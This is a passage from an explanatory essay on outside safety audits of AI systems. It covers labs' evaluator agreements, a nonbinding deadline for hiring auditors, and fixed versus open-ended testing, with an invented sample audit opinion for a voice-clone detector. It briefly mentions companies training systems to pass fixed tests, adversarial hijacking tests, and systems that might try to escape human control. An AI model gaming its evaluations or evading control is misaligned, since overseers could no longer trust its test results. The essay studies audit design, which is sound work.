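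OpenAI has picked one large training run for METR to work on, and METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and a buyer shouldn't count it as an audit, however useful it may be to OpenAI.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators the access an employee has. Mowshowitz argues the November agreements don't meet that promise, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes similar complaints from safety researchers. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

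#### The auditors due by 31 December

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December. They set the date on 3 December at a meeting with the Trump administration's AI task force, under an accord they had signed in September. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and it has no penalties for missing the date, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026).

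The companies will hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have until January to set standards for their internal controls, so they may have to choose their auditors before anyone knows what the auditors will check. A deadline for hiring auditors could still help, because four of the six companies have announced much less than Anthropic and OpenAI. But a company could meet it by hiring a reputable firm for a week to rerun the company's own tests, and the firm's name would make those tests seem more credible than they are.

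### Fixed tests and open-ended attacks

January's standards could require every auditor to run the same tests, or let each auditor choose how to attack the system. There are good arguments for both.

A fixed test lets people compare systems and enforce a limit. Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down because the law set a numerical limit and anyone with the right equipment could measure whether the plant met it. The result of an open-ended attack depends on who carries it out. If one company's auditor breaks its model in two days and another's fails after ten, the first model may be weaker or the first auditor may be better, and a company facing a fine would argue that its auditor was better. EconoTimes cites a similar point from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

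However, a company can train its system to pass a fixed test, and any test collection becomes less informative with reuse. Testers who adapt their attacks also find far more weaknesses, as CAISI's hijacking tests showed.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors of advanced AI have much to verify yet, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that researchers can work out what the standards should be. This is a strong argument for cases like METR's assessment at Anthropic, where two sets of experts were unsure how to interpret the same redacted data. It is weaker for a voice detector, because testers can clearly tell whether a cloned voice got through, and publishing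 the full method for making a successful clone would help fraudsters more than researchers.

For products like the bank's, an auditor can run both a fixed test and an open-ended one, as long as the results are kept separate. The fixed test would use the same procedure for every product, with clones from newly released tools each quarter, and a regulator or a contract could set a pass mark for it. The open-ended test would have no pass mark, because a company fined for every successful attack would look for an auditor who seldom succeeded, and the evidence from Gujarat suggests that it would soon find one.

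### An audit opinion with an expiry date

"Independently tested and 98% accurate" gives a bank almost nothing to work with. An opinion on the first vendor's detector could instead read as follows, with invented results:

> From 11 to 22 January 2027, the auditor tested version 5.2 of the detector at a threshold of 0.7, using an ordinary customer account. The auditor made 300 clones at default settings with six cloning tools released between August and December 2026. The vendor had no part in choosing the tools. The detector missed 15 clones, or 5% (95% interval for further clones from these tools: 3% to 8%). It also flagged 20 of 1,000 genuine calls from a bank's archive, or 2% (1.3% to 3.1%). Two speech engineers and a fraud investigator then spent 30 person-days and 2,400 calls trying to defeat the detector by nine methods. The annex gives the source and date of each method. The team could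 see whether a call got through, but not its score. One method succeeded after 12 person-days, and then got 37 of 100 new clones through (28% to 47%). The other eight failed. The auditor did not test attacks by people who have a copy of the software, or attacks that feed audio directly into calling software. The vendor asked for no redactions. This opinion expires on 22 April 2027, or as soon as the vendor changes the detector or its recommended threshold.

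Testing through a customer account, as described in the first paragraph, stops the vendor from submitting a special version. Reporting misses and false alarms at the same threshold stops the vendor from claiming 2% for each when the two figures come from different thresholds. The vendor may not like the 37% figure, but a bank can compare 12 person-days of skilled work with what it knows about the fraudsters who target it.

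The auditor can work out the expiry date from an assumption about how fast attacks change. If another 3% of all attacks switch each month to tools that get past the detector half the time, as in the bank's earlier example, the miss rate would rise from 5% to the bank's ceiling of 10% in about 3.7 months. Three months is therefore about right, and a year, the period in Local Law 144, would be much too long. The 3% is a guess, so the auditor should state it in the opinion to let a buyer with a different ceiling or better fraud data calculate another date.

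A vendor that updates its product every week would lose its audit opinion every week. To avoid this, the auditor could rerun the fixed test on each update and reissue that part of the opinion with a new date. The open-ended part would keep its old date and version number, and readers could judge how much the product had changed since.

Some published assessments of advanced AI already include parts of this wording. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents in use inside four companies, opens with the dates of the assessment, 16 February to 16 March. It then states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Neither has an expiry date, and assessments of advanced AI may need one even more than assessments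 of voice detectors do. METR's review of Anthropic's July models came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it referred to, and METR had already assessed a newer Claude model in September.

One drawback of expiry dates is that they make the auditor more dependent on the vendor's repeat business. An auditor whose opinions last three months can sell the same vendor four a year, so it loses more if the vendor goes elsewhere. Shorter expiry periods therefore strengthen the case for having someone other than the vendor choose the auditor.
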